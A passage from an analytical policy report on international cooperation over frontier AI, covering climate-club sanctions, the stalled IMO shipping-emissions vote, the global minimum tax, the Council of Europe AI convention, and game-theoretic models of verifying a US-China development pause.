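Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, found such a threshold in a theoretical model and then in simulations of world trade. If the sanctioned states retaliate, sanctions help hold a large coalition together but make a small one less stable than it would be without them. The outcome with no coalition is always stable. In *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions*, Hagen and Schneider (2022) concluded that a club should grow before it threatens sanctions.

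A newer model gives more optimistic results. In *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025) let non-members respond with whatever tariffs serve them best and looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

| Founding members | Highest carbon price | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | $36 | 13.4% |
| European Union and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
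| European Union, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

The best possible carbon price would cut emissions by 41.0% in this model, and a club founded by all three would achieve about two-thirds of that. Even if the EU founded the club alone, the United States would eventually join.

Other work casts doubt on that last result. Hagen and Schneider cite a study by Christoph Böhringer and Thomas Rutherford in which even a trade war was not a credible threat against the United States, because it has too much market power. In *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, a summary of their later research, Hagen and Schneider call both Europe and the United States indispensable to a club that uses sanctions. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also assume that leaving the club becomes more costly as it grows, which makes it easier for the club to expand.

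In all of these models, a government retaliates only with tariffs and only against countries that have already imposed their own. The United States has also threatened countries before they acted, and with penalties that have little to do with trade.

### The vote on shipping emissions

Ships produce nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, a committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, approved draft rules called the Net-Zero Framework. The rules would cover ocean-going ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnes, which account for over 85% of the sector's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

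The rules would limit the emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, with a stricter and a looser target that both tighten over time. In the draft's first year, 2028, the stricter target was 17% below the 2008 average and the looser one 4% below it. Shipowners would pay $100 per tonne for emissions between the two targets and $380 per tonne for emissions above the looser one. Consider a ship that emits 10,000 tonnes a year using fuel at the 2008 average. It would owe

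1,300 × $100 + 400 × $380 = $282,000,

or about $28 for each tonne it emits. The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner fuels and help developing countries.

The United States could not escape this charge by staying out of the agreement, as it had stayed out of Kyoto. Most American trade travels on foreign ships. Members of the existing convention on pollution from ships also apply its rules to visiting ships from non-member countries, so that these ships gain no advantage. American officials said the framework could raise shipping costs by 10% or more. To avoid those costs, the United States had to stop other countries from adopting it.

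The procedure gave them an opening. The framework is an amendment to the convention, and IMO explains that amendments usually become binding by "tacit acceptance". Once two-thirds of the parties voting have adopted an amendment, it takes effect unless enough parties object. This spares each country a separate ratification, which can take years, but it also means that an opponent has to influence only the vote to adopt the amendment.

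In April 2025, 63 states voted for the framework and 16 against. On 10 October, a few days before the vote on adoption, three American cabinet secretaries listed measures they were considering against states that supported it. The measures included banning those states' ships from American ports, charging the ships extra fees, restricting visas for their crews and sanctioning officials who promoted the framework. A week later, Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the decision for a year. The motion passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) called the week possibly one of the most contentious in the IMO's history.

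The threats probably changed some votes, but nobody can say how many, because Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had opposed the framework from the start and some states may have wanted more time to settle its details. Support recovered somewhat once the immediate pressure had passed. At the committee's next regular meeting, which ended on 1 May 2026, 55 countries spoke in favour of the framework and 51 wanted to reopen or weaken it, according to DatamarNews' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*. In September, the draft survived another attempt by the United States and several oil producers to weaken it, according to Schuler's (2026) *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*.

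Even so, five days of talks in late November failed to settle the remaining disputes. The committee did not hold the special session planned for 4 December, at which it could have adopted the rules, and put off the decision to 2027. The United States had proposed replacing the charge with a voluntary reward scheme that would include liquefied natural gas, while Saudi Arabia wanted to let shipowners invest in projects to cut emissions instead. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* reports that any charge will now start in 2029 at the earliest, and that 2030 is the first possible year of compliance.

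Most countries supported the main elements of the framework at the December meeting, according to World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), but a handful prevented agreement. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) reported that Tuvalu's transport minister said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice. The opponents have not defeated the framework, but each postponement gives them most of what they want because shipowners pay nothing in the meantime.

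### The minimum tax and its backstop

In October 2021, more than 130 countries agreed that multinational companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in every country where they operate. Low-tax countries would lose one of their main attractions for foreign companies. A low-tax country might therefore stay out and draw companies away from the countries that joined.

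The negotiators prevented this with the undertaxed profits rule. If a company pays less than 15% tax in a country, and neither that country nor the parent company's home country collects the difference, other countries where the company operates may collect it. They divide it according to their shares of the company's employees and of its tangible assets, such as buildings and machines, weighted equally.

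Suppose a company earns $1 billion in its home country, which has not joined, and pays 11% tax there. The missing tax is 4%, or $40 million. Among the countries that apply the rule, one has 50% of the company's employees and 30% of its tangible assets. Its share is

½ × 50% + ½ × 30% = 40%,

so it collects $16 million. (The numbers are invented and leave out a deduction for wages and assets.)

Most sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, but this one brings them revenue. It also removes the benefit of staying out, because the company pays 15% either way and a country that doesn't collect the money leaves it to another government. Several low-tax countries therefore decided to collect it themselves. Ireland refused a preliminary deal in July 2021 but joined in October, after negotiators dropped wording that left room for a rate above 15%. Ireland and Switzerland introduced their own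 top-up taxes in 2024, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates followed in 2025.

The US Congress never adopted the agreement. Some American companies pay less than 15% at home because of tax credits, such as those for research. In 2023, Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that if the rest of the world applied the agreement, the United States would lose about $122 billion in revenue over ten years by staying out and about $57 billion by joining. On revenue alone, the sanction was strong enough to make joining the better choice.

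However, the United States could also try to make the others withdraw the sanction. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States and told the Treasury to prepare countermeasures. In May, the House of Representatives passed a tax bill that included a retaliatory tax, section 899. It would have raised tax rates by five percentage points a year, up to twenty, for companies and investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule. The Joint Committee expected it to bring in about $116 billion over ten years, so carrying out the threat would also have paid for itself, although many investors feared that it would drive foreign money out of the country.

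The other G7 members gave way within weeks, agreeing in June 2025 to exempt American-owned companies from the undertaxed profits rule and from the rule that lets a parent company's home country collect missing tax. In return, the Treasury asked Congress to drop section 899, and Congress did. More than 140 countries confirmed the exemption in January 2026. It is formally open to any country with a suitable tax system, but only the United States qualified at that point.

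The other countries can still charge a top-up tax on profits that American companies earn within their borders, and the United States has minimum taxes of its own. A transitional exemption had protected American companies' domestic profits through 2025, so most of the revenue the other countries gave up from the undertaxed profits rule was still to come, while section 899 would have hurt their companies almost at once.

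### When sanctions fail or reverse

In the three-state example used earlier, A nets 2 and B nets 0 from a treaty without C. B is only just willing to take part, so C can break up the treaty by threatening B with even a small loss. A state that faces pressure from both sides will join only if

benefit inside − compliance cost + side payment − outsider's penalty for joining ≥ benefit outside − members' sanction.

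In the shipping vote, many small states had to weigh the framework's benefits against the immediate risk of losing access to American ports if they supported it. A state that registers thousands of ships could expect a small share of a global climate benefit, spread over decades, and perhaps some money from the fund. The framework's supporters did not threaten a comparable penalty for voting against it.

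Sanctions also fail when complying with the treaty would cost the target more than any sanction could, as in Nordhaus's model with a carbon price of $100. This would probably be true of a halt to frontier AI. Nordhaus estimated that the United States would lose about $10 billion a year, at 2011 prices, if it were the only region outside a club with a 2% tariff. The largest cloud companies plan to invest dozens of times that amount in 2026. A halt would not destroy all of that investment, and members could set a higher tariff, but the difference in scale suggests that such tariffs would not persuade a government that wanted to continue.

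Members of an AI treaty would also find it harder to carry out their threats than members of a climate club. Nordhaus chose tariffs because a small tariff usually benefits the country that levies it. A group of countries that tried to punish the United States over AI might have to stop buying American chips, cloud services or models, and would then fall behind in AI themselves. Many of them also depend on the United States for defence, which American officials could threaten to reduce. Members of the minimum tax agreement gave way even though both problems were smaller for them.

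The best reply is that sanctions can be useful even if they do not change the strongest state's behavior. Canada joined in 88% of the combinations of carbon price and tariff that Nordhaus tested, and the United States in 70%. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's model, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey are among the first to join a club founded by the EU and the United States, and China, India and Australia are among the last. Ireland's decision on the minimum tax and Taiwan's compliance with the ozone treaty are further evidence. Like Ireland and Taiwan, the early joiners depend heavily on trade with a large group of members and can do little damage by retaliating.

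Even mid-sized states may hold out if their costs are high enough. Bourany (2024) calculated that the best climate club would leave out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, even with a 50% tariff on goods from non-members. Bringing them in would require a lower carbon price for everyone. Such a club can work without a few large polluters, because every tonne its members cut still reduces warming.

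A treaty on frontier AI could not leave out the United States or China in the same way, since they have most of the world's AI compute. Restraint by Canada or South Korea would do little to slow frontier development if neither joined. Once both had joined, mid-sized states would become important, because a company could move its largest training runs to data centres in any country without limits. The two leading states could then threaten sanctions with much less fear of retaliation.

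## The Council of Europe's AI convention: consent bought by weaker duties

A state that others cannot win over with payments or threats may still sign a treaty that requires little of it. European negotiators took this approach with the only binding international treaty devoted to AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Its members had negotiated the text with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan. China, India and Russia took no part.

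The convention sets no limit on compute, training runs or the capabilities of frontier systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that eight of the jurisdictions it studied had negotiated or signed the convention, and that none had taken on a duty aimed at general-purpose AI by doing so. The convention is therefore useful here mainly as evidence of how negotiators win consent.

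### What the parties have to do

The Council of Europe's convention (2024) requires each party to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a city used an AI system to decide who receives housing benefit, the government would normally have to ensure that someone documents the system, that a rejected applicant learns enough to contest the decision, and that an authority will hear the complaint. Parties must also assess the risks of AI systems and, "where appropriate", require tests before their first use.

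The convention's closest provision to a prohibition requires each party only to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights.

Monitoring is light. Each party chooses its own oversight body and reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems and make recommendations, but it has no inspectors.

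Many of the convention's duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), a party can comply by keeping laws it already has, and the drafters did not intend to create new human-rights obligations. For a state with good data-protection and anti-discrimination laws, the compliance cost could be close to zero.

### The clauses that lowered the cost

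| Subject | Operative words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies | "by taking other appropriate measures" | A party need not apply the treaty's principles to companies |
| National security | "shall not be required to apply this Convention" | A party may leave out its security and intelligence work |
| National defence | "do not fall within the scope" | The treaty does not cover military AI |
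| Research and development | "not yet made available for use" | The treaty does not cover unreleased systems, unless testing could interfere with rights |
| Disputes | "any other peaceful means of their choice" | No court can impose a ruling under the treaty |

The research exclusion makes sense in a human-rights treaty, since most violations happen when somebody uses a system. A treaty on frontier AI would have to cover research, because a cap on training applies before a model is released. The other exclusions remove most of what remains, because private companies build the leading models and governments value them partly for defence and intelligence.

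Excluded security work must still be consistent with international law, including human-rights law. The convention forbids reservations, except one for federal states, so a government that disliked a duty had to get the text softened.

Nobody pays a state to join or penalises it for staying out. A party that breaks the rules faces no set penalty, and any party can leave on three to four months' notice. Parties from outside the Council of Europe must help fund the conference. A government's consent therefore depends on compliance costs being low and on how much it values membership.

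### The negotiation over private companies

The drafting sessions were confidential, and the published records of the plenary meetings do not show what individual states wanted (Stoyanova 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Hoxtell (2025) interviewed seven people, most of them participants, and gives the fullest account in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. Some further details were leaked to the press.

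The United States insisted from the start that it could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI, and the Biden administration's executive order on AI applied largely to federal agencies. In mid-2023, American negotiators proposed that the treaty cover other companies only if their government opted to include them. Britain, Canada and Israel supported the narrower scope, according to a forum summary of Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down international treaty* (2023). Japan also took the American side.

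The European Commission, negotiating for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government opted out. It argued that AI can violate people's rights whether a company or a public authority uses it. The EU was writing its own AI Act, which would bind companies anyway, so wide coverage would have required little more of the EU and put similar duties on others.

A coalition of civil-society groups went further in an open letter, calling on the negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally and to reject blanket exemptions for national security. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* reproduces the letter. Companies said little. Hoxtell reports that their attendance fell sharply after the July 2023 draft, because they could see the treaty would not impose new duties on them directly.

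The talks stalled in January 2024. The law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) reported that the United States and its allies had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. The negotiators settled in March. Every party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies, either by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking other measures. It must declare which method it has chosen and can change its declaration at any time.

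Hoxtell calls this result an opt-in, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us about global AI* describes the alternative route as an opt-out. Neither label fits perfectly, because a party cannot ignore companies altogether, as it could have under the American proposal, but has great freedom to decide what to do about them. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain*, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text did not cover public and private actors equally.

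On national security, the two sides' positions were reversed. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments with poor human-rights records could not join while exempting their security services. The Commission had no mandate from EU members to negotiate on the subject, and the Americans eventually gave way. As a result, the treaty left out the duty that each side would have found hardest to accept.

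The EU could compromise because the AI Act would protect its own residents whatever the treaty required. The Commission and many EU members, including Germany, France and Spain, also considered wide participation more important than an ambitious text, so they were willing to accept a weaker treaty if the United States would sign it.

### What the weaker duties bought

The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed the convention on the first day. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe, and the other five are the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay.

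Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. It takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the fifth ratification. Even if four more states had ratified at the end of October, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027, so it was not in force in December 2026.

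This pace is not unusual. The Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which had the same threshold, opened for signature in November 2001 and entered into force in July 2004. The United States ratified it in 2006.

The United States is much less likely to ratify the AI convention soon. The Trump administration rescinded the executive order that had shaped the American position, and a government participant in the talks told Hoxtell that ratification under Trump was highly unlikely. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (June 2026) reported that a State Department official opposed global standards. The United States nevertheless remained on the Dutch list of signatories.

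The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* had already warned that the Senate was unlikely to approve any major new human-rights treaty. If so, the other states weakened the text to satisfy American negotiators who could secure a signature but not ratification. The concession on companies stays in the treaty even if the United States never ratifies. Negotiators of a frontier AI treaty could reduce this risk by making a concession conditional on ratification, for instance through a protocol that lapses if the state that sought it has not ratified by a set date.

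The flexibility may have mattered more to smaller states. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, particularly welcomed the freedom to adapt measures to each country's legal system, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Some parties will also do more than the minimum. Three have declared how they will treat companies: Norway will apply the treaty's principles to them, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

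### Depth against participation

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom defined a treaty's depth as how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. They were answering scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who had observed that states mostly keep their treaties. The Chayeses attributed most violations to vague rules, a lack of capacity or slow adjustment, and thought sanctions were rarely needed.

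Downs and his colleagues replied that states may comply without enforcement because they mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Ten states would each spend 1 on AI safety without a treaty. A treaty that requires each member to spend 2 attracts all ten, and one that requires 6 attracts only three. The added spending is

10 × (2 − 1) = 10 for the shallow treaty, and 3 × (6 − 1) = 15 for the deep one.

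A treaty that required 1 would attract all ten, have perfect compliance and add nothing.

Deeper treaties are also harder to enforce. A member that secretly reverts to its old spending saves 1 under the shallow treaty and 5 under the deep one, so a guaranteed penalty of 2 would deter cheating only under the shallow treaty. The ozone treaty fits this argument because it combined deep cuts with trade restrictions and payments that donors could withhold. Even if every party complies with the AI convention, that will therefore be very weak evidence about whether a compute ceiling could work without enforcement.

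Michael Gilligan's *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) showed that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments arises only if every member must adopt the same policy. If members can accept different levels of duty, a reluctant state can join without weakening what the others do. The choice over companies works this way, because Ukraine's declaration does not prevent Norway from going further. In frontier AI, however, what one leading state will accept depends heavily on its rival's limits, so a treaty that set strict duties for one and loose duties for the other would probably lose the state with the strict duties.

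Stoyanova agrees that the negotiators lowered the level of protection, but argues that abstract duties are not necessarily weak. Judges may use the convention's principles to interpret existing human-rights law, which could make the duties more demanding over time. This would help someone challenging an automated decision in a European court, but would do little to restrain AI training runs.

### Do shallow treaties become deeper?

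The best defence of a shallow treaty is that it brings states into a process that can later impose stronger duties on them. An official feasibility study in 2020 gave three reasons for choosing a framework convention: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to be bound by a framework, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation. The convention's preamble also allows for further instruments on specific issues.

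Some treaties that began with weak duties later became much stronger. The 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer mainly provided for research and information sharing, and the Montreal Protocol added stronger duties two years later. The Council of Europe's own human-rights convention of 1950 let each state choose whether to allow individuals to bring complaints against it and whether to accept the court's jurisdiction. A protocol that took effect in 1998 required states to accept both.

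Others stalled or lost important members. The United States ratified the 1992 climate convention within months but refused the binding targets that the Kyoto Protocol added. In 2018, the Council of Europe opened a protocol to modernise its 1981 data-protection convention, but by mid-2025 too few states had ratified it to bring it into force.

Well-known successes may make framework treaties look more effective than they are, because few people study the ones that never developed. Downs, Kyle Danish and Barsoom examined a range of environmental agreements in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000) and found little support for the idea that starting with broad membership and weak duties leads to deeper cooperation.

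The AI convention's rules make its duties hard to strengthen. An amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it, so each new member adds a veto. If each party independently had a 95% chance of accepting an amendment, the chance that all would accept it would be about 77% with five parties and 36% with twenty. A separate protocol would avoid the veto but would bind only the states that joined it.

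Downs, Rocke and Barsoom proposed the opposite order in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998). In their model, the states that most want cooperation begin with a deep agreement and admit others as they become willing to accept its terms. This protects the treaty's depth, but it suits frontier AI poorly because the most willing states would probably have few developers to restrain.

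## A model of a US-China pause: how much verification each side will pay for

A treaty on frontier AI needs the United States and China, and neither is likely to pause unless it can tell whether the other has paused too. Verification costs money, so each government has to decide how much it is willing to pay for it. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, models this decision formally. In the model, monitoring has to be intense enough to deter cheating and cheap enough that both governments will take part. With Gan's main set of numbers, monitoring can meet both conditions for about a year and a half.

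The numbers are illustrative. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, and he does not present his dates as estimates of how long a real treaty would last. The model is useful for showing how the two conditions interact.

### Two countries and four payoffs

One country leads and the other is six months behind. If the leader halted alone, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. At first, about 81% of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has already discovered, but there is less left to learn as the gap closes. In an agreed pause, both countries stop making their systems more capable. They continue safety research and keep adding compute, which doubles every six months.

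Each government then chooses between pausing and secretly advancing. Survival is worth 1 to it, and full strategic control is worth another 4. The two countries expect to share control equally unless one breaks away and gets all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing reduces a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

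| What happens | Calculation | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It advances and the other does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, the model is a prisoners' dilemma. A country that advances gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other also advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although they would get 2.5 each if both paused. Of the 1.5 that each would gain from cooperating, 0.9 comes from lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from lower development costs.

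### The least monitoring that deters and the most they will buy

The leader proposes a level of monitoring, *m*, which is the average number of times per month that inspectors would discover a secret advance. If the follower accepts, each country pays 27*m* in advance, and if it refuses, they race.

A discovery helps only if it comes early enough for the other country to resume development before it loses its position. The time available is the response window, *w*. The chance that inspectors catch a cheat within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*). A cheat they catch ends up in a race and gets 1.0, while a cheat they miss gets 3.2. Obeying is at least as good as cheating if

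2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)),

which simplifies to *mw* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. Monitoring must therefore be at least 0.383/*w*.

When the pause begins, the window is the 12 months the follower needs to catch up. Monitoring of 0.0319 then gives inspectors a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a side that cheats risks losing 1.5 to gain 0.7.

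Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperation, so 27*m* can be at most 1.5 and *m* at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. This maximum equals the minimum needed to deter cheating when the window is 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months. With a shorter window, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth.

In this example, the threat to resume development if the other side cheats is credible, because a country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 by resuming and only 0.6 by waiting.

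But a country that cheated despite this deterrent would succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted to cut this to 10% would need monitoring of ln(10)/12 = 0.192 at the start. By Gan's formula, that would cost each country 5.2, more than three times its gain from cooperation. The most monitoring either country would pay for gives inspectors a 49% chance of catching a cheat in time. On these numbers, a government that insists on near-certain detection cannot have an agreement, though a less demanding government could.

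### Why the pause has a closing date

Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later has more compute and catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring cost for each country | Net payoff from pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
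| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months, is the last date at which the pause can hold. At month 24, the two countries could still deter each other, but both would rather race for a payoff of 1.0 than pay for the monitoring.

An inspection standard that works at first may therefore fail later. Suppose the treaty requires inspectors to detect cheating within a year. If the follower starts cheating at month 12 and inspectors detect it ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before the detection. Negotiators could schedule an earlier end to the pause or tighten the standard over time, which would be a phased obligation applied to inspections.

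They could also freeze compute. The window would then stay at 12 months, because a side that cheated late would have no more chips than one that cheated early. But a freeze would add the losses of chipmakers and cloud companies to the compliance cost, and inspectors would have to verify the chips as well as the research.

### What moves the date

Gan changes his assumptions one at a time, with a planned pause of 36 months.

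| Change to the main example | Last month the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 55% of control after a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never starts |
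| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |

*After month 31.8, the pause would end on schedule before a cheat could catch up, so the model no longer applies.*

How long the pause can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If that cost doubles, the countries would need a window of 13.79 months, so even the initial 12 months is too short. If it halves, the pause can last almost to its planned end.

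A small imbalance in the expected outcome of a race, with the leader expecting 55% of control and the follower 45%, lengthens the critical window from 6.89 to 8.94 months. The follower's gain from cooperation falls from 1.5 to 1.44, and it has more to gain from sole control because its share would otherwise be smaller.

Matched safety research has the opposite effect. The main example assumes that the follower's safety research progresses half as fast as the leader's. A treaty could require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors verify it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this reduces the risk of catastrophe by 32%. Applying this reduction to the game lowers the risk from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff from pausing to 2.6. The agreement still lasts longer than 18.9 months if verifying the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by no more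 than 27%.

The result holds up less well when the risks change. The game uses risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, which are milder than those in the scenario used for the rest of the paper, where a full-speed race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At that level of risk, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than rejoin the race, so its threat to resume racing isn't credible until 6.1 months of safety research have made racing safer. Nothing would deter cheating before then, and the pause can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from pausing that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1. The 18.9-month result therefore depends on a race being risky enough that the countries gain from pausing, but not so risky that the leader would be unwilling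 to resume it.

It also depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it militarily. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. Finally, the model counts only the resources that monitoring consumes, not the secrets that inspectors might learn.

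### When monitoring costs one country more

China might have to pay more for credible monitoring than the United States, because other governments would trust its regulators less. The calculations below apply the formulas from *Agreements Have a Clock* to unequal monitoring costs, a case the paper does not work out.

Suppose each unit of monitoring still costs the leader 27 but costs the follower 54. At the start of the pause, the follower would pay 54 × 0.0319 = 1.72 for a gain of 1.5, so it refuses. The leader would pay 0.86 for the same gain and come out 0.64 ahead, so it can afford to pay the follower to join. An upfront payment of 0.23 is just enough for the follower to agree, and the leader can pay up to 0.63 and still prefer the pause to racing.

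A payment can work only while the combined cost of monitoring is no more than the combined gain:

(27 + 54) × *m* ≤ 3.0.

Monitoring can then be at most 0.037, which requires a window of at least 10.34 months. The window drops below that shortly before month 6, and from then on no payment can save the agreement. If monitoring cost each country 54, their combined cost at the start would be 3.45 and their combined gain only 3.0, so a payment could not help even then.

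A credible sanction of 0.23 on a follower that refused would have the same effect on its decision.

The timing of the payment also matters, because an upfront payment does not deter cheating. Suppose the leader instead puts 0.5 into an account held by a third party, and the follower loses the money if inspectors catch it cheating in time. Obeying is now worth 3.0 to the follower before monitoring costs, and undetected cheating is worth 3.7. The monitoring needed to deter cheating falls from 0.383/*w* to ln(2.7/2.0)/*w*, or 0.300/*w*, and the agreement can last until about month 14.

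The model leaves out a risk in this arrangement. If the leader got the money back after a discovery, it would have a reason to accuse an innocent follower.

### Penalties that can fall on the innocent

Gan assumes that inspectors never accuse a country wrongly. Real inspectors could mistake a large civilian computing job for a forbidden training run. A heavy penalty for cheating then also threatens a country that intends to obey, and that country may decide not to join.

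In an invented example, secret cheating would gain a country 3, and joining and obeying is worth 2 more to it than staying out. The treaty imposes a penalty *F* on any member that inspectors find guilty. Let *k* be the chance that they find a cheat guilty and *h* the chance that they find an innocent member guilty. The penalty deters cheating if

(*k* − *h*) × *F* ≥ 3,

because only the added risk of punishment counts against cheating. An honest country will join if *h* × *F* ≤ 2.

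| Chance of punishing a cheat | Chance of punishing an innocent member | Smallest penalty that deters | Largest penalty an honest country accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 6.7 | 40 |
| 50% | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25% | 12 | 8 |
| 75% | 25% | 6 | 8 |

Many penalties would deter cheating and still leave states willing to participate, provided that compliant states are rarely punished by mistake. If the chance of wrongful punishment is 25%, no penalty achieves both until inspectors get better at catching cheats. Raising the penalty deters cheating but discourages participation, while reducing wrongful punishment helps with both.

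The penalty in Gan's model is a return to racing, which hurts both countries. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a false accusation ends the pause, whether or not anyone is cheating. Each country's expected gain from cooperation then falls from 1.5 to 1.35, and the last possible month, calculated with the model's formulas, moves from 18.9 to about 16.

### Would the country in front join?

A country that expects to win the AI race has less reason to accept a pause. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) examines this problem and a proposed way to make verification cheaper. Each AI chip would carry a tamper-resistant processor that could prove how the owner had used the chip or block forbidden uses. Independent testers would check a random sample of new devices. If they checked one in a thousand, and a state had compromised a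 thousand devices, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. That is almost twice the 32% chance of detection that is enough to deter cheating at the start of the pause in Gan's model. However, a state could also hide older chips that lack the processor.

In Aarne and Petrie's model, an agreement is worth 1 to each side. Winning a race is worth *W*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe and *q* the country's chance of winning if there is none, it prefers the agreement when

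*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

The paper uses 1.5 for *W* and 10% for *p*. With these values, a country prefers the agreement if its chance of winning is below 74%. This rule applies both to a member tempted to cheat and to an outsider deciding whether to join.

A leader with an 80% chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it would narrowly prefer to stay out of the agreement. Aarne and Petrie point out that it might still join under other plausible values. For example, it would join if it put the risk of catastrophe at 17% instead of 10%. If it put the risk above one in three, it would prefer the agreement even if it were certain to win.

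The laggard could also offer concessions that make the agreement worth more to the leader. It has good reason to, because its own expected payoff from racing is only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. If it can transfer value without loss, giving up slightly more than 0.08 secures the leader's consent and leaves the laggard with almost 0.92. Compensation should go to the side whose participation condition fails, so here the laggard compensates the leader, the reverse of the earlier example.

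The United States would probably be the leader. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If he is right, China would not offer the United States the right to keep its lead and would have to offer something else, such as more intrusive inspections of its own data centres.

Aarne and Petrie's model treats losing to a rival and being destroyed as equally bad, although they admit that most states would rather lose. If losing were worth 0.3, racing would be worth 1.13 to the leader, and the laggard would have to offer the leader 0.13 instead of 0.08.

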